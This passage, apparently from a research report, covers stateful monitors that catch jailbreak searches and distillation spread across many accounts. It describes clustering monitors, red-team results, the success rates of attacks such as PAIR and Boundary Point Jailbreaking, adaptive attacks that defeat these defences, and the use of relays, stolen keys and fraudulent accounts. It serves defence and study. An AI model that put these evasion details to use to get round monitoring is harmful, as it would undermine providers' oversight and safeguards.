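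Blacklight could use such a simple rule because ordinary images are rarely near-copies of each other. In three attacks that Li and colleagues examined, consecutive images were on average 20 to 380 times closer together than random pairs of ordinary images. Any similarity threshold still trades missed attacks against false alarms, and *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) derives upper limits on the detection rate for a general class of these defences. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (Feng, Hooda and colleagues, 2023) tests adaptive attacks, which are designed with the defence in mind. These raised the success rate against four stateful defences, including Blacklight and the 2019 method, from almost 0% to almost 100%.

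### Why text is harder

A detector has to compare what jailbreak queries mean as well as which words they contain, because people can word the same request in many ways. Attacks that alter a picture produce more similar queries, because the attacker has to keep each version close to the original.

Detectors usually group similar queries using *embeddings*. An embedding is a list of numbers that a language model computes from a text, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The detector compares two embeddings by their *cosine similarity*, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and close to 0 if the texts have little in common.

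Ordinary users also send similar requests to language models much more often than they send near-identical photographs. A whole class may ask about the same homework question, for example. A provider therefore must judge whether a group of similar queries has a harmful purpose, and Sabolić and colleagues point out that it must do this across all users' traffic.

### How an online monitor works

*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that groups requests as they arrive. It targets cyberattacks in which a program splits a hacking task into harmless-looking pieces and sends them from different accounts. At modest false-positive rates, a standard monitor that read one conversation at a time caught nearly all attacks that split the task within a single conversation, but only about 20% of those that split it across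 accounts.

The new monitor handles each request in five steps:

1. **Score.** A language model reads the conversation so far and gives it a suspiciousness score from 0 to 1.
2. **Embed.** An embedding model converts the conversation into a list of numbers.
3. **Assign.** The monitor compares the embedding with the centre of every existing cluster, which summarises the embeddings already in it. The conversation joins the closest cluster if the similarity is high enough. Otherwise, it starts a new one.
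4. **Accumulate.** Each cluster keeps a list of its suspicious conversations, with duplicates removed and the highest scores first.
5. **Escalate.** If the request or its cluster is suspicious enough, a second language-model check reads the most suspicious conversations together and decides whether to allow the request.

A request can reach the last step if its own score is high, though not high enough for an immediate refusal, or if its cluster contains enough evidence from other sessions. To check the cluster, the monitor adds up its k highest scores. It starts a review if the sum exceeds one threshold and at least k earlier conversations score above a second threshold.

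Suppose k is 5, the sum has to exceed 2, and each conversation has to score above 0.3 to count. Five conversations with a score of 0.45 add up to 2.25 and start a cluster review, although none looks alarming alone. Two conversations at 0.95 and three at 0.1 add up to 2.2, but they don't start a cluster review because only two count. These numbers are illustrative, and Brown and colleagues tuned the real ones on separate data.

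| Threshold | If it is too low | If it is too high |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity needed to join a cluster | Unrelated conversations end up together | One attack splits into many small clusters |
| Overlap needed to merge two clusters | Different topics merge | An attack stays divided between neighbouring clusters |
| Score that sends a single request to review | Many ordinary requests have to wait for a review | Suspicious requests pass unless their cluster also has evidence |
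| Score that an earlier conversation needs to count as evidence | Busy but harmless clusters go to review | Weak signals never add up |
| Sum of scores that starts a cluster review | More reviews and more false alarms | An attack gets further before anyone checks it |

The model that runs the second check is instructed to give more weight to behaviour that recurs across several sessions than to behaviour repeated within one session. It is also instructed not to refuse a request merely because it mentions vulnerabilities or security competitions, and to treat the suspiciousness scores as hints.

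### The cost of each request

Comparing every new request with every earlier conversation would be slow, and sorting them all into clusters again each time would be slower still. The monitor saves work by comparing the request only with the cluster centres. Brown and colleagues give the cost of one request as

T = O(1) + O(dM + M log M) + qC,

where O(·) means "proportional to, at most". The first term is the suspiciousness score, which costs about the same however much traffic there is. In the second, d is the number of values in an embedding and M is the number of clusters, so dM is the work of comparing the request with all the centres and M log M is the work of ranking the results. In the last, C is the cost of the second check, and q is 1 if the request goes to that check and 0 if it doesn't.

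For example, suppose a provider has a million earlier conversations in 10,000 clusters, and each embedding has 1,000 values. Comparing a new request with the cluster centres takes about 10 million multiplications. Comparing the request with every conversation would take a billion, and reclustering everything by comparing all pairs would take about a million billion. The second check takes much more computation than the comparison with the centres, so the average computation per request depends mainly on how often requests reach that check.

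In the tests, about 99% of requests took hardly any longer than with the standard monitor. The rest included requests that had to wait for the second check. The monitor's memory use grew in proportion to the number of clusters.

### Tests on divided cyberattacks

Brown and colleagues mixed their attacks with harmless conversations from coding and web-browsing agents, with 10 or 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one. They counted an attack as caught if the monitor refused at least one of its harmful requests. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless conversations in which the monitor refused something.

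| Harmless traffic | Monitor | Attacks caught | False-positive rate, counted in conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 times | Stateful | 81.1% to 87.2% | 2.35% to 3.09% |
| 100 times | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 times | Stateful | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 times | Standard | 85.0% | 9.01% |
| 100 times | Stateful | 85.0% | 4.30% |

In the larger stream, the stateful monitor caught about 11 percentage points more attacks than the standard monitor at the same false-positive rate. When both caught 85% of attacks, the stateful monitor disrupted fewer than half as many harmless conversations. But its advantage shrinks as harmless traffic grows very large, and a real provider probably has far more than 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one.

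The false-positive rates are also high for a provider that refuses requests automatically. In a stream of 272 harmful and 27,200 harmless conversations, a rate of 1.47% means about 400 harmless conversations contain a refusal. A provider with a million conversations a day would disrupt almost 15,000 of them.

The monitor also caught attacks earlier. In the larger stream, its 99th-percentile time to detection was 25.4 harmful steps at a setting that caught 85% of attacks, compared with 37.2 steps for the standard monitor at a setting that caught 68.3%. Brown and colleagues counted a missed attack at its full length, so some of this improvement comes from catching more attacks rather than catching the same ones sooner.

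An embedding model trained for the task may group divided requests with fewer false alarms. In *TwinGate*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) trained one to place requests with the same hidden purpose close together, without any account data. In their test, it caught over 76% of the malicious purposes and wrongly flagged fewer than 0.2% of harmless requests, but the test covered divided tasks, not jailbreak search.

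### The two-month red-team exercise

Brown and colleagues then had six people attack successive versions of the monitor for two months. The testers made more than 100,000 attacks in 2,985 sessions, using 1,159 user IDs. They could see the suspiciousness scores and the cluster of each request, which a provider would normally hide from users.

Some testers used ordinary jailbreaks instead of dividing the task, and the monitor helped against these too. The testers tended to reuse variants of the same jailbreak, even after switching to a new user ID. These variants fell into the same clusters, so the second check could compare several of them at once. The monitor flagged harmful requests more often when there was more related activity in other sessions. Additional text within a single conversation helped only up to roughly 8,000 tokens (words or parts of words).

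This is encouraging for detecting automated search, since a search program usually produces many more variants than a person does. But the testers were people working on hacking tasks, so the exercise doesn't show how quickly the monitor would stop a program.

The monitor flagged all 29 sessions in which testers divided a task within one conversation, and 528 of the 644 sessions (82%) in which they tried to mislead the second check. In the exercise, some attacks ended up in several neighbouring clusters, which delayed the review, so Brown and colleagues changed the monitor to examine a set of related clusters for each request. Ambiguous conversations also stayed in a cluster's memory too long and caused false alarms. The final version removes duplicates and passes only the most suspicious conversations to the second check. Brown and colleagues still conclude that a determined attacker can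 hide some of the evidence and complete part of a task.

### Tests on automated jailbreak search

In November 2026, Sabolić and colleagues tested a version of this monitor against the search programs themselves. In their version, a query joins a cluster if its cosine similarity to the centre is at least 0.6. They also simplified the rule for starting a review. Once a cluster contains five different queries, a second model, the cluster classifier, reviews them, even if each one looked harmless alone. If it classifies the cluster as harmful, the monitor blocks every later query that joins it.

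The cluster classifier reads at most eight queries at a time, starting with those that the ordinary classifier blocked. If it allows a cluster of n different queries, it reviews the cluster again when the number reaches n + 5 or 2n + 1, whichever is larger. It therefore reviews a cluster at 5, 11, 23, 47 queries and so on, and a harmless cluster that grows to 1,000 different queries gets only eight reviews.

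Sabolić and colleagues ran each attack on 35 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public test set, first against a stateless classifier and then against the stateful defence. They mostly chose requests that are difficult for Boundary Point Jailbreaking. An attack counted as successful if the defence allowed a query containing the full harmful request, whether or not a model would have answered it.

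| Attack | Query limit per request | Success against the stateless classifier | Success against the stateful defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Point Jailbreaking | 250,000 | 77% | 0% |
| PAIR | 9,600 | 80% | 9% |
| Independent attempts, similar to Best-of-N | 4,800 | 60% | 11% |

Boundary Point Jailbreaking failed because the monitor blocked its cluster within a few queries. After that, the monitor blocked every similar query, so the results no longer showed which prompts were better. Splitting the queries among many accounts would have made no difference, because the monitor blocks queries regardless of who sent them.

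The attack also failed on 10 easier requests, each with a limit of 30,000 queries. But 35 requests is a small sample. Even if they had been chosen at random, zero successes would be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 8%.

PAIR succeeded on three of the 35 requests and the independent attempts on four, so learning from earlier replies no longer gave PAIR an advantage. PAIR's result also depended on how well both the attack and the defense were tuned. With better settings, its success rate rose to about 26%, or 49% with ten times as many queries. Sabolić and colleagues then improved the ordinary classifier's instructions, which cut the stronger version's success rate to 0% on 15 requests without increasing false positives.

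They also built a second defence based on Clio, an Anthropic system that summarises conversations and groups the summaries by topic. The defence compares queries by their text, a short summary of the request and a safety model's internal representation of it. A query joins a cluster if it is similar on any one of the three. This version also cut the success rate of Boundary Point Jailbreaking to 0%. Its cluster classifier reads only the summaries, so a provider could expose less of a customer's text to review. But adaptive attacks defeated both defences, with success rates of up to 100%.

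### False positives and limits of the evidence

The first defence blocked 3.5% of harmless queries, compared with 0.35% for the stateless classifier. Someone who sends 20 harmless queries a day would have about five blocked each week, instead of one every two weeks. The real figure would probably be higher, because Sabolić and colleagues removed borderline prompts from the harmless traffic before the test.

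These errors come from blocking whole clusters. If the cluster classifier wrongly judges a group of ordinary questions harmful, the monitor also blocks anyone who later asks a similar question. An attacker could make this worse. The researchers raised the false-positive rate by 5.2 percentage points while controlling only 0.1% of the traffic.

Changing the settings helps only somewhat. A lower similarity threshold puts more ordinary queries into large clusters that the monitor then blocks, while a higher one splits an attack into clusters too small to review. Waiting for up to 20 queries instead of 5 before a review led to far fewer reviews but left the false-positive rate about the same. Sabolić and colleagues suggest improving the cluster classifier's instructions but didn't test whether that would lower the rate.

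The study's defences were largely general-purpose language models with written instructions. Classifiers trained for the purpose might make fewer mistakes on both single queries and clusters. The harmless traffic came from public chat collections, which may differ from what a provider receives. Only one of the 35 harmful requests concerned chemical or biological weapons or drugs, so the study offers little evidence about the subjects providers guard most heavily. It also didn't measure what the extra storage and reviews would cost.

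The monitor had no account information either, which makes the test harder than a provider's real task. A provider could check whether the queries in a cluster come from thousands of long-standing customers, as a popular homework question might, or from a few accounts opened the day before.

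## Finding coordinated accounts when none looks unusual alone

An attacker who keeps replacing closed accounts has to pay for the new ones. If a provider closes each account after 20 queries, the 660,000 queries that Davies and colleagues sent against Constitutional Classifiers would require 33,000 accounts. The query fees came to only $330, so the cost of the search would depend mostly on the price of an account.

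### What the accounts would cost

Suppose a search sends N queries at a fee of f each, the provider stops each account after L queries, and each account costs a. The attacker then pays

N × f + (N/L) × a.

In this search, f was about a twentieth of a cent. With L = 20, the accounts would cost as much as the queries if each account cost one cent. The table gives the cost of the accounts alone for 660,000 queries.

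| Queries per account | Accounts needed | At $0.10 each | At $1 each | At $10 each | At $40 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 33,000 | $3,300 | $33,000 | $330,000 | $1,320,000 |
| 90 | About 7,300 | $730 | $7,300 | $73,000 | $293,000 |
| 1,000 | 660 | $66 | $660 | $6,600 | $26,400 |

Good evidence on account prices is scarce. Okta, a company that runs login systems for other businesses, found a seller asking 40 dollars for a ready-made account with an AI video service, but the seller had a history of cheating buyers. Where sign-up is free, an account may cost almost nothing. *How fraudulent AWS accounts feed a Claude distillation market* (Dekker, 2026) analyses an open-source program that automatically creates free Amazon accounts with access to Claude. But even at ten cents each, 33,000 accounts would cost ten times as much as the queries.

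*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* found that some newer safeguards cost far more than 330 dollars to defeat. Even so, if accounts cost one dollar each, limiting each account to 20 queries would add 33,000 dollars to the cost of a search of 660,000 queries.

A PAIR search of 90 queries would need only five accounts, which cost 5 dollars at one dollar each and 200 dollars at 40.

### Renting access instead of buying accounts

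An attacker can also rent access from a relay, a service that passes its customers' requests to a model through its own pool of accounts. *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud* (Lenhard, 2026) describes a package of Anthropic credit officially worth $3,333 on sale for 425 yuan (about $60). The cheapest relay in Lenhard's comparison charged 97.8% less than the official price. One relay that Okta examined used the free credit cloud companies give new accounts, and its status page showed 881 users.

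Other relays use stolen API keys, the codes that let a program use a customer's account. *LLMjacking* (David, 2026) describes findings by Google's threat intelligence team about a service that sells unlimited access for about $60 a month. Google believes the service runs on stolen keys. Some victims of key theft received more than $100,000 in fraudulent charges in one day.

When the relay's operator charges a flat monthly fee, the operator bears the cost of each closed account, so the table above may overstate what an attacker would pay. The operator would have good reason to drop a customer whose queries keep getting accounts closed, but it's unclear how quickly.

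### Distillation campaigns

Companies that copy AI models already use accounts on this scale. In *distillation*, a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers. Companies commonly and legitimately distill their own models, but Anthropic forbids competitors from distilling Claude. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. One relay network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation queries with requests from unrelated customers.

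A search with 33,000 accounts would therefore be slightly larger than these three campaigns combined. A large company or an established relay could run that many accounts, but most individuals probably couldn't.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes other campaigns, which differed greatly in how heavily they used each account. The averages below are calculated from Anthropic's figures.

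| Company, according to Anthropic | Accounts | Exchanges | Period | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, at its peak | More than 3,500 | Almost 3 million | 1 day | About 860 |
| Zhipu | 273 | About 770,000 | 10 days | About 280 |
| Xiaomi | More than 1,500 | More than 400,000 | 20 days | About 13 |
| Moonshot | 5,380 | Almost 300,000 | 10 days | About 6 |

A limit on query volume could catch accounts that send hundreds of queries a day, but it would miss Moonshot's accounts, which sent fewer queries than many ordinary users do. According to Anthropic, Moonshot was forwarding questions from its own customers, who thought Moonshot's model was answering them.

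### Linking accounts through payment, device and network data

To find coordinated accounts, a provider can look for details they share, such as a payment card or a device. It treats each account as a point and draws a line between any two that share such a detail. If accounts A and B share a card, and B and C share a device, then all three belong to one candidate group, even though A and C have no direct link.

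| Data | Possible link | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | The same card or billing details | A family, or a company that pays for its staff |
| Device | The same browser or hardware characteristics | A shared computer in a library or laboratory |
| Network | The same IP address or proxy service | An office, a university or a mobile network |
| Identity | The same document, face or company registration | One person with separate work and private accounts |
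| Timing | Accounts that start and stop together | Scheduled jobs |

The provider has to weigh each shared detail by how rare it is. If it linked every pair of accounts with the same IP address, it could group thousands of strangers who use one university network. A payment card shared by ten accounts is much stronger evidence of a link.

Anthropic says it traced the campaigns through IP addresses, request metadata and other signs of shared infrastructure. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent traffic in coordinated bursts. In some cases, other companies had seen the same groups on their own platforms. Anthropic now shares technical indicators with AI labs and cloud providers.

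A well-funded group can hide many of these links. One of Alibaba's pools had nearly 5,000 accounts that used disposable email addresses, virtual payment cards and home internet connections. When Anthropic banned them, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another pool. This is partly why Anthropic now tries to trace such accounts to an organisation instead of banning them individually. In September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint warning about these campaigns.

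Attempts to hide links between accounts can leave traces. The account-creation program Dekker analysed forges the browser characteristics that Amazon checks, and Dekker suggests that defenders could recognise the program by its randomised forgeries.

### What identity checks add

Anthropic and OpenAI both ask some users to prove who they are. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says a check may happen when a user accesses certain capabilities, during routine platform checks, or as part of other safety or compliance measures. The user must show a physical passport, driving licence or national identity card, and may also need to take a live selfie. An organisation must also give its legal name, address and registration number. OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* says only that the company occasionally asks for proof such as a government ID, and that it makes no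 exceptions.

Anthropic also uses these checks against resale. Its systems can require verification when they detect signs of a relay or of use from a country Anthropic doesn't serve, and Anthropic bans accounts that fail. In February, it tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which fraudsters had exploited most often.

An identity check makes accounts harder to obtain and gives the provider another way to link them. If every account needed a different person, an attacker using 33,000 accounts would have to recruit that many people or obtain that many convincing identities. A provider could also recognise someone who returns after a ban. Okta recommends a cheaper measure, requiring a passkey (a login credential tied to a device) at sign-up. It had not yet seen passkeys in any of the sign-up fraud it tracks, though it sells this technology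 and concedes that passkeys won't stop a determined person.

But these checks apply to the account's owner, who may not be the person sending the queries. A stolen key still works if its owner passed the check, and a relay's customers never go through one. Checks also burden honest users, so providers have reason to limit them to suspicious accounts and sensitive capabilities.

### Finding a group from its queries

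If an attacker hides all these links, the provider still has the queries. In *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (October 2026), the independent researcher Snigdha Chandan Khilar studied how well those queries can reveal a distillation campaign.

Khilar used WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and treated each anonymised IP address as an account. Khilar developed the detectors on the first part of the data, about a million user messages over 56 weeks, then fixed their design and tested them once on 17 later weeks. In each test, 50 coordinated accounts replaced ordinary ones. Together they sent about 1,640 queries a week, or roughly 33 each, the same as a typical account in the sample. In the simplest campaigns, the queries were maths problems from a public training set.

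The monitor works in four steps:

1. **Summarise.** It converts each query into an embedding and combines an account's embeddings into a profile of its topics.
2. **Compare.** It measures how the profile differs from ordinary traffic in the previous four weeks. The result is a list of numbers, yₐ, for account a.
3. **Group.** It looks for accounts whose profiles differ from ordinary traffic in the same direction.
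4. **Score.** It measures how strongly the group concentrates on a topic and raises an alarm if the score exceeds the threshold from past weeks.

Khilar's most robust detector, called hollowed selection, first subtracts the week's average difference from each account's list. It then compares every pair of accounts a and b by the cosine similarity

Rₐᵦ = (yₐ · yᵦ) / (|yₐ| |yᵦ|).

The method sets each account's similarity to itself to zero, so an account with one very unusual interest can't dominate the result. It then computes the leading eigenvector of the table of similarities to find the accounts that most strongly differ from other users in a shared direction. A campaign account that also sends ordinary queries differs less from other users, but still in the same direction.

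The other two detectors choose groups differently. The basic detector gives more weight to accounts that differ strongly from ordinary traffic. The multi-group detector scores up to 20 possible groups and keeps the highest score. The table shows how often each detector raised an alarm on the later weeks. The last row gives the false-positive rate per weekly sample of accounts, not per account.

| Traffic | Basic | Hollowed selection | Multi-group |
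|---|---|---|---|
| Maths problems from 50 coordinated accounts | 86% | 100% | 97% |
| Random real user prompts from 50 coordinated accounts | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Harmless maths evaluation from 10 accounts | 87% | 100% | 97% |
| Harmless maths evaluation from 3 accounts | 88% | 34% | 93% |
| Ordinary traffic only | 1.8% | 1.9% | 1.9% |

Monitors that judged each account alone caught at most 1% of the campaigns in the development weeks. Both kinds of monitor faced campaigns of the same size, so this is a strong result for group detection. When the basic detector raised an alarm in those weeks, 94% to 100% of the accounts it listed belonged to the campaign. But it listed only 12% to 31% of the campaign's 50 accounts, or about 6 to 16, so investigators would have a reliable place to start but would still have to find the rest.

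Khilar had aimed for false alarms in 1% of samples, so a provider should expect about twice the false alarm rate it aims for. Thresholds set once on early weeks did worse, raising alarms in 12% of later weeks that contained no attack. Shuffling accounts between weeks to simulate ordinary traffic also failed, because it breaks up the groups that ordinary users form.

Attackers can weaken these detectors. When each account also sent ordinary queries, the basic and multi-group detectors caught none of the campaigns in the later weeks, while hollowed selection caught 50% to 96%. Hollowed selection's detection rate fell from 98% to 32% when a campaign grew slowly enough to influence the thresholds. Because recent weeks may already contain the attack, Khilar recommends keeping a fixed copy of older traffic and thresholds alongside the recent ones. The same risk complicates the regular recalibration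 that a single-account alarm needs.

### The limit set by ordinary users

Ordinary users form groups too, such as a class with the same homework, so a monitor that searches for the most coordinated group will always find one. It can detect a campaign only if the campaign stands out more than the most coordinated group of ordinary users. Khilar calls this limit the *benign-coordination barrier*.

Suppose the provider accepts false alarms in a fraction α of weeks without an attack. The barrier is then the score that the highest-scoring ordinary group exceeds in only that fraction of weeks. With α = 1%, a campaign has to exceed a score that no ordinary group exceeds in 99% of attack-free weeks.

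If some ordinary groups behave exactly like the campaign, no improvement to the detector can solve the problem. Let π be the chance that such a group appears in a given week. A detector that catches the campaign with probability d will also raise an alarm about the ordinary group with probability d. This alone produces false alarms in a share πd of weeks, so πd can't exceed α and

d ≤ α/π.

With α = 1%, a harmless lookalike that appears in one week out of ten limits detection to 10%. If it appears every other week, the limit is 2%.

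The evaluation scripts in the table are one such lookalike. A customer running a public maths test from ten accounts set off each detector as often as the distillation campaign did. The monitor detects that a group of accounts has moved to an unusual topic together, but not why. Relays that forward real users' questions, as Moonshot's did, could be even harder to detect, because their queries may be no different from ordinary customers'. Khilar didn't simulate a relay.

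The barrier also changes over time. Khilar measured the strongest common direction in real traffic before and after shuffling queries between accounts. In the development weeks, real traffic scored 1.14 times as high as shuffled traffic, so ordinary users were hardly more coordinated than chance. In the later weeks, it scored 2.22 times as high. A provider would have to measure this on its own traffic, which may differ greatly from public chats.

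### Small groups in a large population

The tests described so far favour the monitor, because the 50 coordinated accounts made up 14% to 50% of each sample. Among 100,000 accounts, they would be only 0.05%. When the share was 2.5% or lower, Khilar found no detector that both caught campaigns reliably and kept false alarms near the target.

The main difficulty was finding the right accounts. In one series of tests, the basic detector's success rate fell from 100% to zero as coordinated accounts fell from 20% to 0.5% of the population. When Khilar gave the detector the correct list of accounts, their score as a group exceeded the threshold at every population size. But when the detector had to find them itself and their share was small, it selected groups of ordinary users instead.

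The multi-group detector found 93% to 100% of the simplest campaigns among up to 10,000 accounts, but only when its threshold was fitted to the attack-free traffic under test. With a threshold set from past traffic, the best version raised false alarms in 5% of samples.

Data that links some of a campaign's accounts helps a great deal in finding the rest. Khilar started with 15 of a campaign's 50 accounts (30%) and added the accounts most similar to them, which recovered 96% to 100% of the campaign. This worked among 2,500 to 10,000 accounts, but it again relied on a fitted threshold, and Khilar also supplied the number of accounts to find. A provider that links a few accounts through a payment card could use those accounts' queries to find others that share no card, device or address.

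Khilar also simulated a test of whether a suspected group is connected to other accounts. The provider slows down the group in randomly chosen weeks and checks whether its work moves to other accounts then. Because the weeks are random, ordinary changes in traffic are unlikely to match them. If the suspected group contained about half of the campaign, the test caught every campaign that moved its work. But it took 12 weeks, and it also raised an alarm in 82% to 98% of runs with a harmless team whose software switches accounts automatically.

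### What carries over to jailbreak search

Khilar tested only distillation, so any conclusion about jailbreak search is an inference. But the two activities overlap. One company in Anthropic's September report sent over 12,000 requests, each with a different technique for extracting Claude's hidden reasoning, then used the techniques that worked in a larger campaign. An April 2026 White House memo, quoted by the law and national security publication Lawfare, describes distillation through tens of thousands of proxy accounts, combined with jailbreaking.

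Jailbreak search should be easier to detect than distillation in one respect, because it causes many flags, whereas a distillation query can look harmless. A distiller can also hide among real users' questions, though the answers it collects will be less useful. A search program is much less able to hide because it has to keep testing prompts that the classifier might block.

Flags could help with the problem of small shares. Suppose that 33,000 search accounts operate among 10 million accounts, that each account sends 20 queries in a week, and that the classifier flags 30% of the search's queries and 0.35% of everyone else's. The search accounts are only 0.33% of the total, well below the share at which Khilar's detectors failed. The provider then sets aside every account with fewer than two flags:

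| Assumption about ordinary users' flags | Ordinary accounts left | Search accounts left | Search accounts' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each flag is independent | About 22,000 | About 33,000 | 60% |
| A flag raises the chance of another on the next query to 50% | About 330,000 | About 33,000 | 9% |

Either share is large enough that group detection might work. But the remaining accounts would include biology classes, safety testers and evaluation scripts, so the most coordinated ordinary groups might stand out more than they do in general traffic. An attacker who spread the search over several months would have a smaller share in any one week, but would have to wait longer for a jailbreak.

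Once the provider has linked some accounts, it can add up their scores from the sequential test as if they were one account. With the earlier settings for ordinary accounts, a search raises the score by an average of 1.09 per query, and the alarm goes off at 13.8. An account that stops after five queries reaches only about 5.5 on average, but three such accounts reach about 16 together. If flags are independent and the provider linked the accounts without looking at the flags, the one-in-a-million limit on false alarms still holds for each group.

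Khilar's scoring rule would probably need to change to detect jailbreak searches. It gives high scores to groups that concentrate on a topic without sending many near-identical queries, whereas a search program sends mostly near-identical queries. Repeating prompts lowered detection only slightly in Khilar's tests, from 79% to 73%, but a jailbreak search repeats itself far more, so clustering by similarity suits it better.

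A weekly check would also be too slow for many searches. The search against GPT-5's classifier took two days, and a PAIR search that needs only five accounts could finish much sooner. Five accounts would be hard to find by looking for unusual coordination across millions, so the provider would have to rely on a shared payment card or device, or on similar prompts.

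## Acting on an alarm without blocking legitimate users

An alarm means that activity from an account or group of accounts looks like a jailbreak search. The alarm may well be wrong, as in the earlier example, where 10 of 11 flagged accounts belonged to innocent customers. The provider can respond to a doubtful alarm with measures milder than a ban, and ban only accounts it has checked.

### The range of responses

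| Response | Effect on a search | Cost to a wrongly accused user | What the attacker learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closer review | None until the review ends | Some loss of privacy, perhaps short delays | Usually nothing |
| Slower service | Greatly delays long searches, barely affects short ones | Waiting; a busy app may stop working | Little, if it looks like an ordinary rate limit |
| Weaker model | Makes answers less useful at once, but the search may continue | Worse answers | Nothing, unless the provider announces the change or the answers give it away |
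| No access to risky topics | Ends the search on those topics at once | Severe for biologists and security staff, small for most others | That the provider has noticed activity on that topic |
| Suspension | Stops the account at once | No work until the provider lifts it | That the provider has noticed the account, and roughly when |
| Ban | Stops the account for good | Loss of the account, and perhaps of saved work and credit | The same as a suspension |

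An automated search can keep sending queries while an alarm waits for review. At the pace of the search against GPT-5's classifier, even a 10-minute review would let through thousands more queries, and an alarm left in a queue over a weekend could be reviewed too late. The provider can avoid this by automatically slowing or pausing the account and having a person decide whether to ban it.

Limiting a flagged account's query rate works well against the largest searches. At 1,000 queries a day, a search of 660,000 queries would take almost two years, but a PAIR search of 90 queries would still finish on the first day. A limit of 10 queries an hour would make the PAIR search take nine hours, but it would also make the service useless for most companies' apps.

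Moving a flagged account to a weaker model gives an attacker less expert help but may not end the search. If the same safety classifier guards both models, the search still reveals which prompts the classifier allows, and the attacker can later use the finished prompt on the stronger model from another account. If the provider can reliably recognise a topic, blocking the whole topic removes that feedback, because every version of the prompt gets the same refusal.

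How sure the provider needs to be depends on what a mistake costs. Let p be the probability that an alarm is right, B the benefit of stopping a real search, and C the cost of the same response to an innocent customer. On average, the response is worthwhile if

pB > (1 − p)C.

Acting on alarms that are right 9% of the time is worthwhile only if the benefit of restricting an attacker is at least about 10 times the harm of restricting a legitimate user. If 91% of alarms are right, the benefit only has to be a tenth of the harm. The harm also grows with the length of the restriction. Pausing 1,000 innocent accounts for an hour takes away 1,000 hours of customer access, whereas suspending them for 11 days takes away 264,000.

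Visible responses to an alarm help the attacker estimate the alarm threshold. A provider could delay its bans to hide the threshold, but the search would continue in the meantime. It could also secretly give the account worse answers, but a wrongly flagged customer would then be paying for worse service without knowing there was anything to appeal.

### Microsoft's process for Azure OpenAI

Microsoft documents the full process from flag to ban. Classifiers first check the customer's prompts and the model's replies for categories of harm and give each finding a severity level. A second system then scores the customer's pattern of use, based on how often harmful content appears, how severe it is, whether the behaviour looks intentional and how the pattern is changing. Repeated jailbreak attempts count as a sign of intent, so they make a high score more likely.

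The sequential test described earlier treats every flag alike. Microsoft's scoring could distinguish between some customers that the test cannot, such as a biologist with many mild flags and someone who repeatedly tries to get around the safeguards. It would help less with a safety tester, because their jailbreak attempts are also intentional.

A high score leads to a review. By default, a language model checks a sample of the suspicious prompts and replies. If the model's confidence is too low, or no automated review is available, an authorised employee may read them and confirm or correct the finding. The employee needs a manager's approval for access and must use a secured workstation.

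Once the review confirms abuse, Microsoft emails the customer. The customer usually gets a chance to explain or fix the problem before Microsoft suspends or ends access, except in severe or recurring cases. This is sensible when the customer is a company with a misbehaving user, but the email also warns attackers, so the exception for recurring abuse is important.

A start-up running its first batch job can apparently look enough like an attacker to be blocked, and the block can come before any explanation. In *Azure AI Foundry*, a question on Microsoft's support forum, Le (2026) described losing the ability to deploy any model after running a small batch of requests. The block had lasted several days, and Le didn't want to pay for support to remove it. A Microsoft moderator replied that the abuse detection system had temporarily blocked the resource, that repeated or very frequent requests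 can cause this, and that Le would have to appeal. The moderator didn't say which pattern had set off the alarm.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic do

OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) lists warnings, limits on access and termination among the company's possible actions, and says the choice depends on the severity of the violation, earlier violations and the law. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) similarly lists warnings, suspensions and terminations. Both companies let users appeal. OpenAI says only that it may notify a user of its reasons, while Microsoft promises an email.

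OpenAI's technical documentation describes several intermediate steps. If an account has recently sent many cybersecurity or biology requests that look risky, OpenAI may temporarily run additional checks on all of its requests to GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, including those on other subjects. The checks cover both ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex, so activity in one can affect the other. They end after a period without enough risky activity, and new risky requests can extend them. If the alarm was false, the checks do fairly little harm because the user can keep working.

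OpenAI describes delaying GPT-5's reply while a check runs. If the check fails, the user sees none of the answer. An attacker then learns little except that the query failed, but Boundary Point Jailbreaking needs only that information.

When suspicious cybersecurity activity passes set thresholds, OpenAI may take the stronger step of temporarily revoking access to the models concerned and returning a specific error code. The code makes the restriction clear to both honest developers and attackers.

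The effect on legitimate users also depends on whom the provider blocks. Thousands of people may use one company's app through a single OpenAI account. If the company attaches a separate identifier to each user's requests, OpenAI can revoke access for one person, but without identifiers it may revoke access for the whole organisation. OpenAI tells developers that identifiers make one user's misuse less likely to disrupt everyone else. An attacker can also provoke blocks that fall on ordinary users.

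OpenAI's GPT-5 documentation says that after a high-confidence violation, OpenAI blocks the user's identifier completely and can't currently unblock it. A wrongly blocked person would need a new identifier, but OpenAI also asks companies to stop blocked users from opening new accounts. OpenAI can still cut off the whole organisation's access after repeated violations by different users. The company running the app therefore has to do some of OpenAI's enforcement and deal with some of its mistakes.

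OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibit both circumventing safeguards and unsolicited safety testing, so OpenAI can close an account for running a jailbreak search without showing that its owner wanted to build a weapon. They also require prior approval for any service that gives other people direct access to OpenAI's models, so OpenAI can close an unapproved relay's accounts even if it can't tell which customer ran the search.

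### Published numbers of bans and appeals

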